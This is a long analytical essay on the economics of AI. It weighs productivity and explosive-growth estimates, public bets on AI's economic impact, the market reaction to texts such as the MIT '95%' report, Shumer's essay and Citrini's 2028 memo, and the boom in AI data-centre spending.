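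MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports that Acemoglu bases his estimate of the share of tasks on a 2023 study by researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere, which found that AI could help with about 20 percent of the tasks in American jobs. He assumes that firms will find AI worth its cost for only 23 percent of those tasks, or 4.6 percent of all tasks (0.20 × 0.23). In *Don't Believe the AI Hype*, he takes the cost saving from experiments with writing and customer service, which suggest that AI cuts labour costs by 27 percent. Labour is only a little over half of the cost of a task, so the total saving is 14.4 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percent a year.

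Acemoglu then lowers the estimate to below 0.53 percent, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear standard of success. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the harder tasks as those that depend on context and have no objective measure of success. Acemoglu expects total output to rise slightly more than productivity, by 1.1 to 1.6 percent over the decade, because firms will also invest in AI.

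Doubling either the share of tasks or the savings per task would double the gain, but the share of tasks has far more room to rise. If AI saved twice as much on the same tasks, the gain would be 1.3 percent. If firms used it for every task in the original 20 percent, the gain would be 2.9 percent. If it affected half of all tasks and cut their cost by 30 percent, the gain would be 15 percent, though even this would not win MacAskill's bet if it took ten years.

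The 4.6 percent is also the weaker of the two inputs, because the 20 percent predates capable agents and the 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision (software that interprets images), which is a poor guide to language models. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes the more basic objection that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but leaves out the channels that could matter most. Savings on existing tasks do not include the value of a new drug, or of research that goes faster because AI does part of it. His method is reasonable for a technology that makes some office work cheaper, but it cannot rule out the possibility that AI will do much more.

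More recent estimates based on the same method are still low. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities, and projects that AI will raise output by 1.5 percent by 2035. In the 2026 scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, the gain is much larger, up to 32 percent by 2030. If that gain came over three years, the economy would grow by about 12 percent a year, so their extreme scenario would probably also fall short of MacAskill's target.

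### Growth that speeds itself up

The argument for explosive growth starts from long-run history. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) points out that world output has grown faster and faster over the last 10,000 years, although growth in the richest countries has been steady for the last 150. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. This loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. If AI could do the work of people, including researchers, the economy could again turn extra output into extra workers by building more chips.

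*Explosive growth from AI automation* gives a condition for growth to accelerate, which is that doubling both research effort and the inputs an economy can accumulate must more than double output. Suppose that doubling those inputs multiplies output by 2^α, and that doubling research effort improves technology by a factor of 2^0.32. Doubling both then multiplies output by 2^(α + 0.32), which is more than 2 if α exceeds 0.68. Today the economy can accumulate machines but not workers, so α is about a third and doubling both raises output by only 57 percent. If AI can replace workers entirely, α could approach 1, and doubling both would multiply output by about 2.5. Reinvesting the extra output would then make each doubling faster than the last.

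The result depends heavily on the 0.32, which comes from a study by Bloom and colleagues. They found that ideas are getting harder to find, so the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) argues that the return on research would fall from 0.32 towards zero if AI researchers multiplied without limit. It also warns against applying the experience of one industry to the whole economy. A pizzeria can invest its profits in making pizza more cheaply until people tire of pizza and want hamburgers, and ideas for better pizza may be useless for hamburgers.

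This objection is reasonable, because nobody has ever observed an economy with a billion researchers. But it holds only if the return to research falls a long way. If α were 0.9, research would need a return of only 0.1 to keep growth accelerating. The foundation's essay itself predicts that AI will cause a temporary speed-up that "could be quite dramatic", which might be enough to produce the single year that MacAskill needs.

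### What people still have to do

Another objection is that bottlenecks could limit growth even if research stays productive. Suppose AI does half of the economy's tasks at no cost, people still have to do the other half, and every product requires both kinds of task in fixed proportions. If all the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, output doubles and then stops growing. Moll's side would win the bet if the doubling took ten years, since growth would be about 7 percent a year, but MacAskill's side would win if it took four, since growth would be about 19 percent a year.

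In practice, customers and firms can partly replace one task with another. Demirer and colleagues put this elasticity of substitution, σ, at 0.25 for the stages of software production. If AI does a share *a* of all tasks in unlimited amounts, and workers move freely to the rest, output can grow at most by a factor of (1/(1 − *a*))^(1/(1 − σ)). This simple formula leaves out machines and buildings.

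With *a* at 30 percent, the limit is about 1.6 if σ is 0.25 and about 2.5 if σ is 0.61. If the automation took five years, growth would be about 10 percent a year in the first case and about 20 percent in the second. The winner of the bet could therefore depend on σ, which economists have barely measured for AI.

The higher value of σ is the default in GATE, Epoch AI's model of the economy. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) were surprised that growth in the model could exceed 20 percent a year once AI had automated only 30 percent of tasks. They then added three obstacles: AI companies that capture only part of the benefits of their research, investors who are unsure how much AI can automate, and displaced workers who cannot move to other tasks. With all three, the model economy still grew by 12 percent a year when AI had automated 40 percent of tasks.

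GATE also produces results that its makers reject. With default settings, the economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely, and the best level of AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, about half of everything the world's workers earn in a year. The model leaves out delays in adopting AI and shortages of robots for physical work, so it is useful for seeing what happens if AI can do a growing share of tasks, but not for predicting when that will happen. Potlogea and Ho conclude that nobody should be confident that explosive growth is impossible or that it is certain.

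Bottlenecks could slow AI research as well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several, including human labour, data, and computing power for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives two conditions for research by AI to keep accelerating. Each doubling of total research effort must at least double both capability and efficiency, which determines how many automated researchers a given number of chips can run. If capability lags, AI cannot take over the remaining tasks, and the people doing them hold up the work. The number of automated researchers stops growing if efficiency lags.

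Growth can be very large even with bottlenecks, which economists often present as a reason to expect modest growth. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that people will always have to verify AI's work, so growth cannot become infinite even if AI does 99 percent of everything else. But in an example where tasks must be done in fixed proportions, output could still rise a hundredfold if people did only 1 percent of them, which is about 17 percent a year over thirty years. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a recent model in which growth becomes explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

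Estimates of AI's effect on growth vary widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites both Acemoglu's estimate of an extra 0.12 percent a year and former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast of 30 percent or more by the end of this decade. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, one debater gave a 65 percent chance of explosive growth once AI automates the vast majority of human tasks, while the other gave 10 to 20 percent.

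Those odds apply only after AI has automated most work, so the chance by 2033 must be lower. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), Scott Alexander, who helped write "AI 2027", expects output to shoot up in the late 2030s and early 2040s. If he is right, Moll and Ho will win several years before the boom.

### DeBoer's offer to Alexander

In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered Alexander a bet of $5,000 that AI would not seriously disrupt the economy in the next three years. As Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, quotes him, deBoer chose economic statistics because AI companies can keep changing what they mean by terms such as AGI. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists 17 conditions, all of which have to hold on 14 February 2029 for deBoer to win. They include:

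- Unemployment in the United States is no higher than 18 percent.
- No occupational category of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has lost half or more of its jobs.
- Real output is between 30 percent lower and 35 percent higher than in February 2026.
- Output per hour has not grown by more than 8 percent in any year, or 20 percent over the three years.
- The S&P 500, an index of large companies' shares, is between 60 percent lower and 225 percent higher.
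- Employment in professional and business services has not fallen by more than 35 percent.

The other conditions cover prices, profits, wages and inequality.

According to *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*, Alexander declined the proposed date but said he would make the same bet for 2036, since he did not expect AGI until the early 2030s and thought its economic effects might take a few more years. TBPN's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026) reports that deBoer saw this as a familiar trick of making an extravagant claim and retreating to a milder one when challenged.

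The accusation is unfair to Alexander. In June he gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2027, and a 25 percent chance that AI will be doing half of all knowledge work within three years of AGI. If the two are independent, the chance of both is about 6 percent, and even then the disruption might come after February 2029. Someone with those beliefs should refuse an even bet that ends in 2029.

DeBoer has a better case against people who gave earlier dates. In the same month, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, predicted that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest. Suleyman should therefore have been willing to take deBoer's bet.

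Critics of the bet complained that deBoer's idea of a normal economy was far too generous. He would still win if output grew by 35 percent in three years, or 10.5 percent a year. He would also win if unemployment reached 17 percent, which is higher than at the worst point of the Covid pandemic. DeBoer replied to Kling that he had set the limit so high because of the pandemic, when unemployment reached almost 15 percent for reasons unrelated to AI. He did not want to lose because of another disaster. This is a sensible defence of the 18 percent limit, but it means that his victory would be weak evidence that AI had changed little.

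The condition on occupations has the opposite fault. The BLS sorts jobs into 22 major groups and more than 800 detailed occupations, and deBoer did not specify which he meant. If each category independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing half its jobs in three years, the chance of this happening to at least one would be about 2 percent for the major groups but 55 percent for the detailed occupations. One commenter suggested interpreters and translators as a likely case. DeBoer could lose his $5,000 only because machine translation became very good.

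### Seventeen conditions at once

If deBoer's 17 conditions are independent and each has a 90 percent chance of holding, the chance that all hold is 0.9^17, or about 17 percent. Yet in February 2026 users of Manifold, a play-money prediction market, put the chance that deBoer would win at 61 percent. Kling's estimate was about 60 percent, provided that the condition on occupations did not cover tiny ones.

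The 17 percent is wrong because the conditions are strongly related. A collapse in office work would raise unemployment, cut professional employment and push down wages at the same time. If there were a 10 percent chance of an upheaval that breaks every condition and a 90 percent chance that they all hold, each condition would have a 90 percent chance of holding, and so would all 17 together.

The separate prices for the conditions on Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"* ranged from 71 to 92 percent. Multiplying them would give deBoer only an 8 percent chance. But the chance that all the conditions hold cannot exceed that of the least likely one, so it could be at most 71 percent. Traders put it at 61 percent, which is close to treating the conditions as a single event.

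The 71 percent was for the condition on occupations. Taken at face value, these prices imply that some category of jobs has halved in about three quarters of the cases where deBoer loses. His 39 percent chance of losing is therefore a poor measure of how likely traders thought an economic revolution was.

The prices are unreliable anyway. Traders gave an 8 percent chance that the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality that runs from 0 to 1, would reach 0.60, although the American figure has stayed below 0.5. Anyone who thought this almost impossible could buy "no" at 92 and receive 100 in 2029, but that is a return of less than 3 percent a year in play money, so few people bother to correct the price. An economist who wanted to know the chance of mass unemployment by 2029 would learn more from Kling's reasons than from Manifold's prices.

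### Amodei's forecast and the evidence on jobs

DeBoer made his offer partly in response to Amodei, who had claimed, according to TBPN's account of the interview, that AI would destroy 50 percent of all jobs within a couple of years. Amodei's published forecast is much narrower. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. He described a possible future where cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10 percent a year "and 20% of people don't have jobs". He repeated the warning about entry-level jobs in his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology".

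Amodei's forecast could come true and deBoer could still win his bet. The forecast's five years end in May 2030, more than a year after deBoer's deadline. Most of its range of 10 to 20 percent unemployment is also below deBoer's limit of 18 percent. Testing the forecast properly would require counting entry-level office jobs in 2030.

The overall labour market gave his forecast little support when deBoer made the offer. American unemployment was between 4 and 5 percent, and over 20 million more people would have to be out of work for it to reach 18 percent. The Budget Lab at Yale found in October 2025 that the mix of occupations had not changed unusually fast since ChatGPT appeared.

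Young workers are the exception. The 19 percent employment gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found is in the jobs most exposed to AI, so it affects roughly the group Amodei warned about. AI may not be the only cause, because companies had hired heavily in 2021 and cut back when interest rates rose, which hurt beginners in fields such as software. But in the first version of the study, from 2025, the researchers still found a gap when they compared workers within the same firms, which makes a general slump in technology companies a less likely explanation.

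A gap of 19 percent relative to other workers is much smaller than the loss of half of all entry-level office jobs. It probably reflects fewer new hires more than dismissals, so it could widen for years without raising unemployment much. The evidence is good enough to take Amodei's warning about beginners seriously, but there is still almost no evidence for his figure of 10 to 20 percent unemployment.

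Productivity figures are also ambiguous. TBPN's account of the interview puts productivity growth at 2.7 percent for 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade, and deBoer is right to be cautious about a single year. His historical argument is weaker. He says that American productivity grows no faster today than in the mid-1990s, before most people used the internet. He leaves out the decade of faster growth in between, and AI could bring a similar period of growth without coming near any of his limits.

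### What bets can and cannot settle

A bet forces people to say exactly what they expect. MacAskill and Moll spent two days on X agreeing on their terms. They named the official statistic they would use, set a procedure for close results, and even ruled out counting AI systems as part of the population.

Holden Karnofsky's bet with the economist Bryan Caplan leaves more to judgement. Caplan explains in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Caplan judges the outcome himself, and he has promised to count production that official statistics might miss, such as the output of factories that AI systems run in space for their own purposes.

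Karnofsky's target is a level of world output rather than a rate of growth. Output would have to grow by about 7 percent a year to quadruple in twenty years. Steady growth at that pace would be extraordinary, but someone who had bet on a single year of 15 percent growth would still lose.

In *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$*, Grilo (2025) describes a bet on whether the US unemployment rate will average more than 8 percent in 2027.

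| Bet on a large change | Bet against it | Event | Deadline | Stakes | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen | Moll and Ho | US output per person 15% above its previous peak | End of 2033 | $60,000 against $240,000 | 20% |
| Karnofsky | Caplan | World output four times, or half, its 2024 level | End of 2044 | $1,000 against $5,000 | 17% |
| Manheim | Grilo | US unemployment above 8% on average | End of 2027 | $1,000 against $2,000 | 33% |

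The 33 percent reflects more than expectations about AI. Manheim said he was partly worried about a recession under President Trump, which could win him the bet without AI having replaced anyone. He also admitted that he thought the odds were close to fair. A commenter objected that people who accept fair odds just to show they are willing to bet reveal less about their beliefs than people who insist on a clear advantage.

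In Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, Caplan concedes that he will probably lose an earlier bet about AI to Matthew Barnett, who is very optimistic about AI, but he is ready to bet against Barnett again, this time on economic growth. These positions are consistent, because AI can improve faster than Caplan expected without making the economy grow any faster.

The main weakness of these bets is that they will be settled too late to help anyone making plans this year. If growth stays ordinary, MacAskill's side will not owe anything until early 2034, and Caplan will have to wait until about 2045. For now, the bets show only that a few well-informed people disagree.

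Most of the stakes are also small for the people involved, although Ho's $200,000 is not. MacAskill and Moll's group put no money aside, so payment depends on everyone's honour and reputation.

Extreme outcomes make it even harder to collect on a bet. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead". He could be right and never win a bet on growth. Karnofsky's bet counts a catastrophe that halves world output, but it cancels the payment if either man dies first. Someone who refuses to bet on disaster may therefore still expect it.

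Caplan and Yudkowsky got around this problem in 2017 by having Caplan, the sceptic, pay first. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030.

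## Three texts that moved opinion and share prices, 2025 and 2026

The bets on growth will take years to settle, but investors bet on AI every day by buying and selling shares. When prices fell sharply in 2025 and 2026, some brokers and journalists blamed texts that investors had just read: a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on companies' AI projects, an entrepreneur's essay about his own work, and a fictional memo dated 2028. All three changed how people talked about AI. Whether they moved prices is harder to establish, because investors had other news to react to at the time.

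### The report behind the "95 percent"

*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) is a study of how companies use generative AI, written for NANDA, an MIT project that develops ways for AI agents to work together. In the first half of 2025, the researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. They labelled their findings preliminary, but their summary begins with the claim that "95% of organizations are getting zero return" on $30 to $40 billion of investment.

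The figure comes from a count of how far organisations got with AI tools built for a particular task, such as analysing contracts. Sixty percent had looked into such tools, 20 percent had piloted one, and 5 percent had put one to successful use. The failure rate among those that ran a pilot was therefore 75 percent. The popular claim that 95 percent of pilots fail counts the 80 percent of organisations that never ran one as failures. Challapally and colleagues encouraged this mistake by also writing that only 5 percent of pilots were earning millions.

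They counted a tool as successful if users or executives said it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profits. Their appendix defines success differently, as use beyond the pilot phase with measurable results. A tool can fail either test and still be worth its price. A procurement executive at a pharmaceutical company asked them how anyone could put a number on software that helps a team work faster. They also concede that six months may be too short to judge a complex system.

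If the percentages refer to the 52 organisations, 5 percent is only two or three of them. Even if the sample had been random, three successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1 and 16 percent. The report also gives inconsistent figures for the share of AI budgets that goes to sales and marketing, 50 percent in one place and about 70 percent in another.

Journalists then changed what the 5 percent meant. Estrada (2025) wrote in Fortune that about 5 percent of pilots achieve "rapid revenue acceleration", which is a much harder test than a lasting gain in productivity. Redmond Channel Partner's *MIT Finds Only 1 in 20 AI Investments Translate into ROI* (2025) applied the figure to investments instead of organisations, although one organisation can make dozens of investments.

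Many readers also missed a contrary finding. Workers at more than 90 percent of the companies used personal chatbot accounts for their jobs, while only 40 percent of the companies had bought a subscription (Fortune, 2025). General chatbots did far better than specialised tools, since 50 percent of organisations had piloted them and 40 percent had gone on to use them. One corporate lawyer preferred ChatGPT to the $50,000 contract tool her firm had bought. As METR's first trial with programmers showed, preferring a tool doesn't prove that it makes someone more productive, but her preference is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is useless at work.

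Challapally and colleagues blame the failures on tools that don't remember or learn from feedback, and recommend AI agents and frameworks, including their own project's. They may be right about the cause, but they had an interest in finding that existing tools were failing.

The report is decent evidence that few companies could point to a large benefit from specialised AI tools in early 2025, but poor evidence that 95 percent got nothing. In McKinsey's surveys, 37 percent of firms reported at least some effect on profits.

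American technology shares fell on 19 August 2025, the day after Estrada's article, and several newspapers named the report as a cause. But Sam Altman had told reporters a few days earlier that investors were overexcited about AI, and traders were waiting for a speech by the head of the Federal Reserve. The report may have contributed, but nobody can tell how much from a single day with three plausible causes.

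### Disappointment with GPT-5

The report reached an audience that was already sceptical. OpenAI had released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many people who had waited more than two years for a successor to GPT-4 found it underwhelming. Some concluded that AI progress was ending.

Narayanan and Kapoor gained readers from this disappointment but objected to the reasoning behind it. In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, they question the evidence of people whose view of where AI is going changes with an update to one product. By the same logic, they add, a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone doubt their own forecast of slow change. They regard GPT-5 as a sign that OpenAI was putting more effort into a usable product. Altman had sometimes said this, but the constant hype obscured it.

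They are right that GPT-5 was weak evidence of a slowdown. On METR's measure, the length of task that models could complete doubled about every five months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 looked like a small step partly because OpenAI had released other models since GPT-4, so users compared it with a model from a few months earlier.

Still, one product can be a good reason to revise an expectation that depended on it. Someone who had predicted that GPT-5 would do most office work by itself should have admitted in August 2025 that the prediction was wrong.

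### Shumer's essay from experience

Six months later, opinion swung the other way. Matt Shumer, the head of a small AI company, posted "Something Big Is Happening" on X on 10 February 2026. Fortune published a shorter version the next day as *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026). It compares the moment to February 2020, when few people yet took Covid seriously.

Shumer bases his argument on his own job. He describes an app to an AI agent in plain English, leaves for four hours, and returns to a finished product that the agent has already tested by clicking through it. A few months earlier, he still had to make corrections along the way. SFist (2026) reports that he tied his alarm to two models released on 5 February, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Opus 4.6. He expects people in law, finance, medicine and other office work to have the same experience within one to five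 years. He advises paying for the best model, practising with it for an hour a day, and being careful about taking on debt.

According to *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*, the post had more than 20 million views within a day and 65 million after two days. Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening* gives a later total of over 80 million. X counts a view when a post appears on a user's screen, so far fewer people will have read all 5,000 words.

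Shumer was probably right that the tools had recently become much better, as Demirer and colleagues' results for Claude Code suggest. But his own account is weak evidence of how well they worked, because programmers are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Eadicicco also recalls that in 2024 AI researchers accused Shumer of exaggerating the performance of his company's model, and that he apologised.

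Shumer's account of his own job describes what has already happened, but his claims about lawyers and accountants are predictions, even though he writes, "We're not making predictions." They rest on a few conversations, including one with the managing partner of a law firm, and on forecasts by the heads of AI companies. Siegler accepted that AI was transforming programming but doubted that other industries would change as smoothly. Pavón's *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* attacked the comparison with Covid, arguing that a virus spreads whatever institutions do, while AI has to get through purchasing departments, regulators and liability rules. Shumer mentions such obstacles but thinks they only delay the change.

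*Something big is happening in AI* (Chilson and Frazier, 2026) agreed that AI can complete long and complex tasks but called the tone and other conclusions of Shumer's essay irresponsible. That is too harsh on his advice to try a $20 tool and save some money, which does little harm even if he is wrong about everything else.

One of his claims already looks too strong. He wrote that if AI "even kind of works" on a task today, it will almost certainly do that task nearly perfectly in six months. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents still often needed a person's help with research tasks lasting a few hours.

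Shumer's essay cannot have started the fall in software shares, because he mentions in it that software companies had just lost $1 trillion in value in a week. CNN traced that drop to an Anthropic tool for particular industries, such as law and finance, released before the essay. On 12 February, two days after he posted the essay, the S&P 500 fell 1.6 percent, according to Choe (2026), in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*. Investors were selling shares in any company that AI might harm, and the essay may have added to their fear.

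Shumer cites the market's fear as a sign that disruption is coming, while others cite his essay as a reason for the fear. Anyone who counts the essay and the share prices as separate evidence is therefore partly counting the same thing twice.

### A memo from 2028

Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", appeared on Sunday, 22 February. Citrini, a little-known investment research firm, wrote it with Alap Shah in the form of a memo from June 2028 that looks back on a disaster. The disaster unfolds in these steps:

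1. AI agents become so good at programming that companies can build software they used to rent, and software firms have to cut their prices.
2. Software firms lay off staff and spend the savings on AI, and so do their customers. Because many programs charge per user, each customer's layoffs cost software firms more revenue.
3. Agents that shop for consumers always find the lowest price and avoid card fees of 2 to 3 percent, which ruins the business of delivery apps and card companies.
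4. Office workers who lose their jobs spend less, so other companies sell less and replace more workers with AI to protect their profits.
5. Software firms default on loans from private lenders, who had raised part of the money from life insurance customers.
6. Formerly well-paid borrowers struggle with their mortgages, which threatens a $13 trillion market.

In Citrini's scenario, by June 2028 unemployment is 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 is 38 percent below its October 2026 peak. Citrini calls this "a scenario, not a prediction", gives it no probability, and says it is certain that parts of it will not happen. The text contains no new data, but it introduced many investors to the argument that AI could succeed beyond all expectations and still be bad for most shares.

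linas, in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, reports that 16 million people read the memo on X. Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the crash of 2008, shared it with the comment "And you think I'm bearish."

### The market on Monday, 23 February

The S&P 500 fell 1 percent the next day. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". Newsquawk (2026), a news service for traders, wrote that the memo had "seemingly sparked" the fears about AI. Choe (2026), in *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*, attributed the fall both to President Trump's decision on Saturday to raise a new import tariff from 10 to 15 percent and to worries about AI competitors, and didn't mention the memo.

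Early on Monday, the day after the memo became public, S&P 500 futures (contracts that indicate how the market will open) were down only 0.22 percent, and *Stocks sell off as traders wake up* (Edwards, 2026) attributed the mood to tariffs. According to *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* (Sosnick, 2026), the index opened almost unchanged and briefly rose before it dropped. That pattern fits the memo spreading among traders during the morning, but it could also fit other AI news.

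Individual companies are more informative than the index, because the memo named some of them.

| Company | Fall on 23 February | Named in the memo? | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13.1% | No | Anthropic said Claude can modernise old COBOL programs |
| CrowdStrike | 9.8% | No | Anthropic released a tool that finds security flaws |
| KKR | 8.9% | Yes | A rival lender had restricted withdrawals the week before |
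| Capital One | 8.8% | Yes | Tariffs |
| American Express | 7.2% | Yes | Tariffs |
| Mastercard | 5.8% | Yes | Tariffs |
| Visa | 4.5% | Yes | Tariffs |

The two largest falls in the table, IBM's and KKR's, had causes other than the memo. *Stock Market Update*, a running commentary for traders, linked IBM's fall to Anthropic's news about COBOL, an old programming language that many large organisations still depend on. KKR, an investment firm that owns and lends to software companies, had begun to fall the week before, after the Financial Times reported that the lender Blue Owl was restricting withdrawals.

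The fall in card companies' share prices is the best evidence that the memo mattered. The same commentary attributed it to fear that AI would reduce spending by high earners, the danger Citrini describes. Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026) linked American Express's fall to research on AI and job losses. American Express fell more than Mastercard, and Mastercard more than Visa, the same order as in the memo.

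Fear of a recession could also explain that order, because it hurts American Express and Capital One, which lend to their customers, more than Mastercard and Visa, which only process payments. Higher tariffs could have caused that fear, but the tariff had risen by only five points, and a fall of 7 percent seems large for that.

Economists use event studies to test claims of this kind. They estimate how a share normally moves with the market, subtract that from its move after the event, and check whether the remainder is unusually large. If Mastercard normally moves in step with the S&P 500, the market explains 1 point of its 5.8 percent fall, leaving 4.8 points unexplained. The method can show that something unusual happened to Mastercard, but it cannot separate the effects of two pieces of news that arrive together.

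The memo probably pushed down the shares of card companies. The case that it made the whole index fall is weak, because a 1 percent daily loss is common and the tariff news alone might explain it.

### Whether the crisis makes economic sense

A market can react to a scenario that would never happen. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports that Frank Flight of Citadel Securities, a trading firm, replied that Citrini misunderstood basic macroeconomics and how technologies spread.

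The macroeconomic objection is that the money a company stops paying its workers goes to somebody else. In Citrini's example, a company that spent $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. The workers lose $30 million. AI suppliers receive $15 million of it, and the other $15 million goes to the company's owners, or to its customers if competition forces it to lower its prices. Total spending falls only if the recipients spend less of the money than the workers would have. If the workers would have spent 90 percent and the recipients spend 50 percent, demand falls by $12 million instead of $30 million. Money that AI suppliers spend on chips and data centres also counts as demand.

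Citrini also says much more about the companies that lose than about the customers who gain. If agents cut the cost of software, deliveries and card payments, households and firms have more money for other things.

Citrini's best reply is that the top tenth of American earners account for more than half of consumer spending, so a wave of layoffs among them could do serious economic damage before anyone else spent more to make up for it. But many of them also own shares, and their wealth would rise with company profits, at least at first.

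The government could also respond. Citrini is right that lower interest rates cannot bring back jobs that AI does more cheaply, but lower rates and payments to households can raise spending. In the memo, politicians argue for too long and do too little. That could happen, but it is an assumption about politics and does not follow from what AI can do.

The speed of the memo's scenario is its least plausible part. The newsletter writer linas estimates that the economy would have to change 10 to 12 times as fast as it ever has, while everything that normally limits a crisis fails at once. The memo's wave of layoffs begins in early 2026, but in August Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found no widespread loss of jobs. Slower versions of the scenario remain possible, and lenders who financed software companies could lose money even if the whole economy doesn't collapse.

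### How a text can move prices without new facts

The best-known case dates from a Sunday in May 1998, when The New York Times ran a front-page article about a possible cancer treatment licensed to a small company called EntreMed. The company's shares had closed at about $12 on Friday. On Monday they opened at $85 and closed near $52. The economists Gur Huberman and Tomer Regev later pointed out that the journal Nature and several newspapers, including the Times itself, had reported the same discovery more than five months earlier. The shares stayed above $30 for the next three weeks, so the effect was not just momentary confusion.

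One explanation is that a vivid account makes an outcome seem more likely. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people rated a deadly flood caused by an earthquake in California as more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America from any cause. The first can't be more likely, since the second includes it, but the earthquake makes the flood easier to picture. Citrini's memo is also easy to picture, with invented news headlines, real company names and a product manager who ends up driving for Uber. michaelxbloch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom* started from the same premise and told an equally orderly story in which the economy thrives, so a consistent story isn't necessarily a likely one.

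Even a small change in belief can move prices noticeably. In the memo, the S&P 500 peaks near 8,000 and then loses 38 percent, which would leave it about 28 percent below its level on the Friday before publication. An investor who had never considered this outcome, and now gave it a chance of just under 4 percent, would value the index 1 percent lower. The fall on Monday does not show that investors believed the memo, because they may have thought it very unlikely and still sold some shares as a reasonable response to a risk they had overlooked.

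Investors also have to guess what other investors will do. In 1936, John Maynard Keynes compared this to a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that most other readers will find prettiest. A trader might think that Mastercard is worth $500 a share and that Citrini's memo is nonsense. If he expects frightened investors to push the price down to $475 tomorrow, he can still sell at $500 today and buy the share back for $25 less. A widely discussed text affects these guesses especially strongly because each reader knows that the others have seen it.

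Sosnick, a strategist at the brokerage Interactive Brokers, had not read the memo when he named it as the reported cause of Monday's fall, and he had not heard of Citrini until that day. Almost two weeks earlier, he had noticed that investors had stopped looking for companies that AI would help and started looking for those it would ruin. They had already sold shares in software firms, then in insurance brokers, wealth managers, estate agents and logistics companies. When investors are looking for likely losers, a text that names the next ones can help traders judge what others are likely to sell, even if it provides no reliable information about 2028.

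## The AI spending boom and the share-price fall of autumn 2026

In February 2026, investors sold shares in companies that AI might ruin. In October they began selling shares in the companies that build AI, because they doubted that the enormous spending on data centres would pay off. Share values fell by trillions of dollars within seven weeks, even though some of these companies were reporting record sales.

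### What companies spend and what they earn

Capital expenditure is spending on lasting assets, which for AI means mainly data centres and the chips in them. The biggest spenders are the hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run huge networks of data centres. Most forecasts put their data-centre spending in 2026 at around $750 billion, according to *AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026). David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, has compared AI spending with AI revenue since 2023.

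Outsiders have to estimate how much the hyperscalers earn from AI. econjared's October 2026 article *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time*, which calls AI a financial bubble, estimates that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX have invested about $1.2 trillion in AI since 2024 and earned $277 billion from it. To break even, they would need revenue of $2.4 trillion over the next six years, including at least $520 billion in the next year, about three times the estimate for this year.

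Anthropic's figures are more reliable, because a company has to publish its accounts before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 2 November. American rules require audited annual accounts in such a filing but allow unaudited figures for the months since. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports revenue of $4.59 billion for 2025, a figure that has therefore probably been audited. The figures for 2026 are probably unaudited.

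Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter of 2026, from $11.56 billion to $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, is right that growth slowed, since revenue had more than doubled in the second quarter, but 47 percent in three months is still extraordinary growth.

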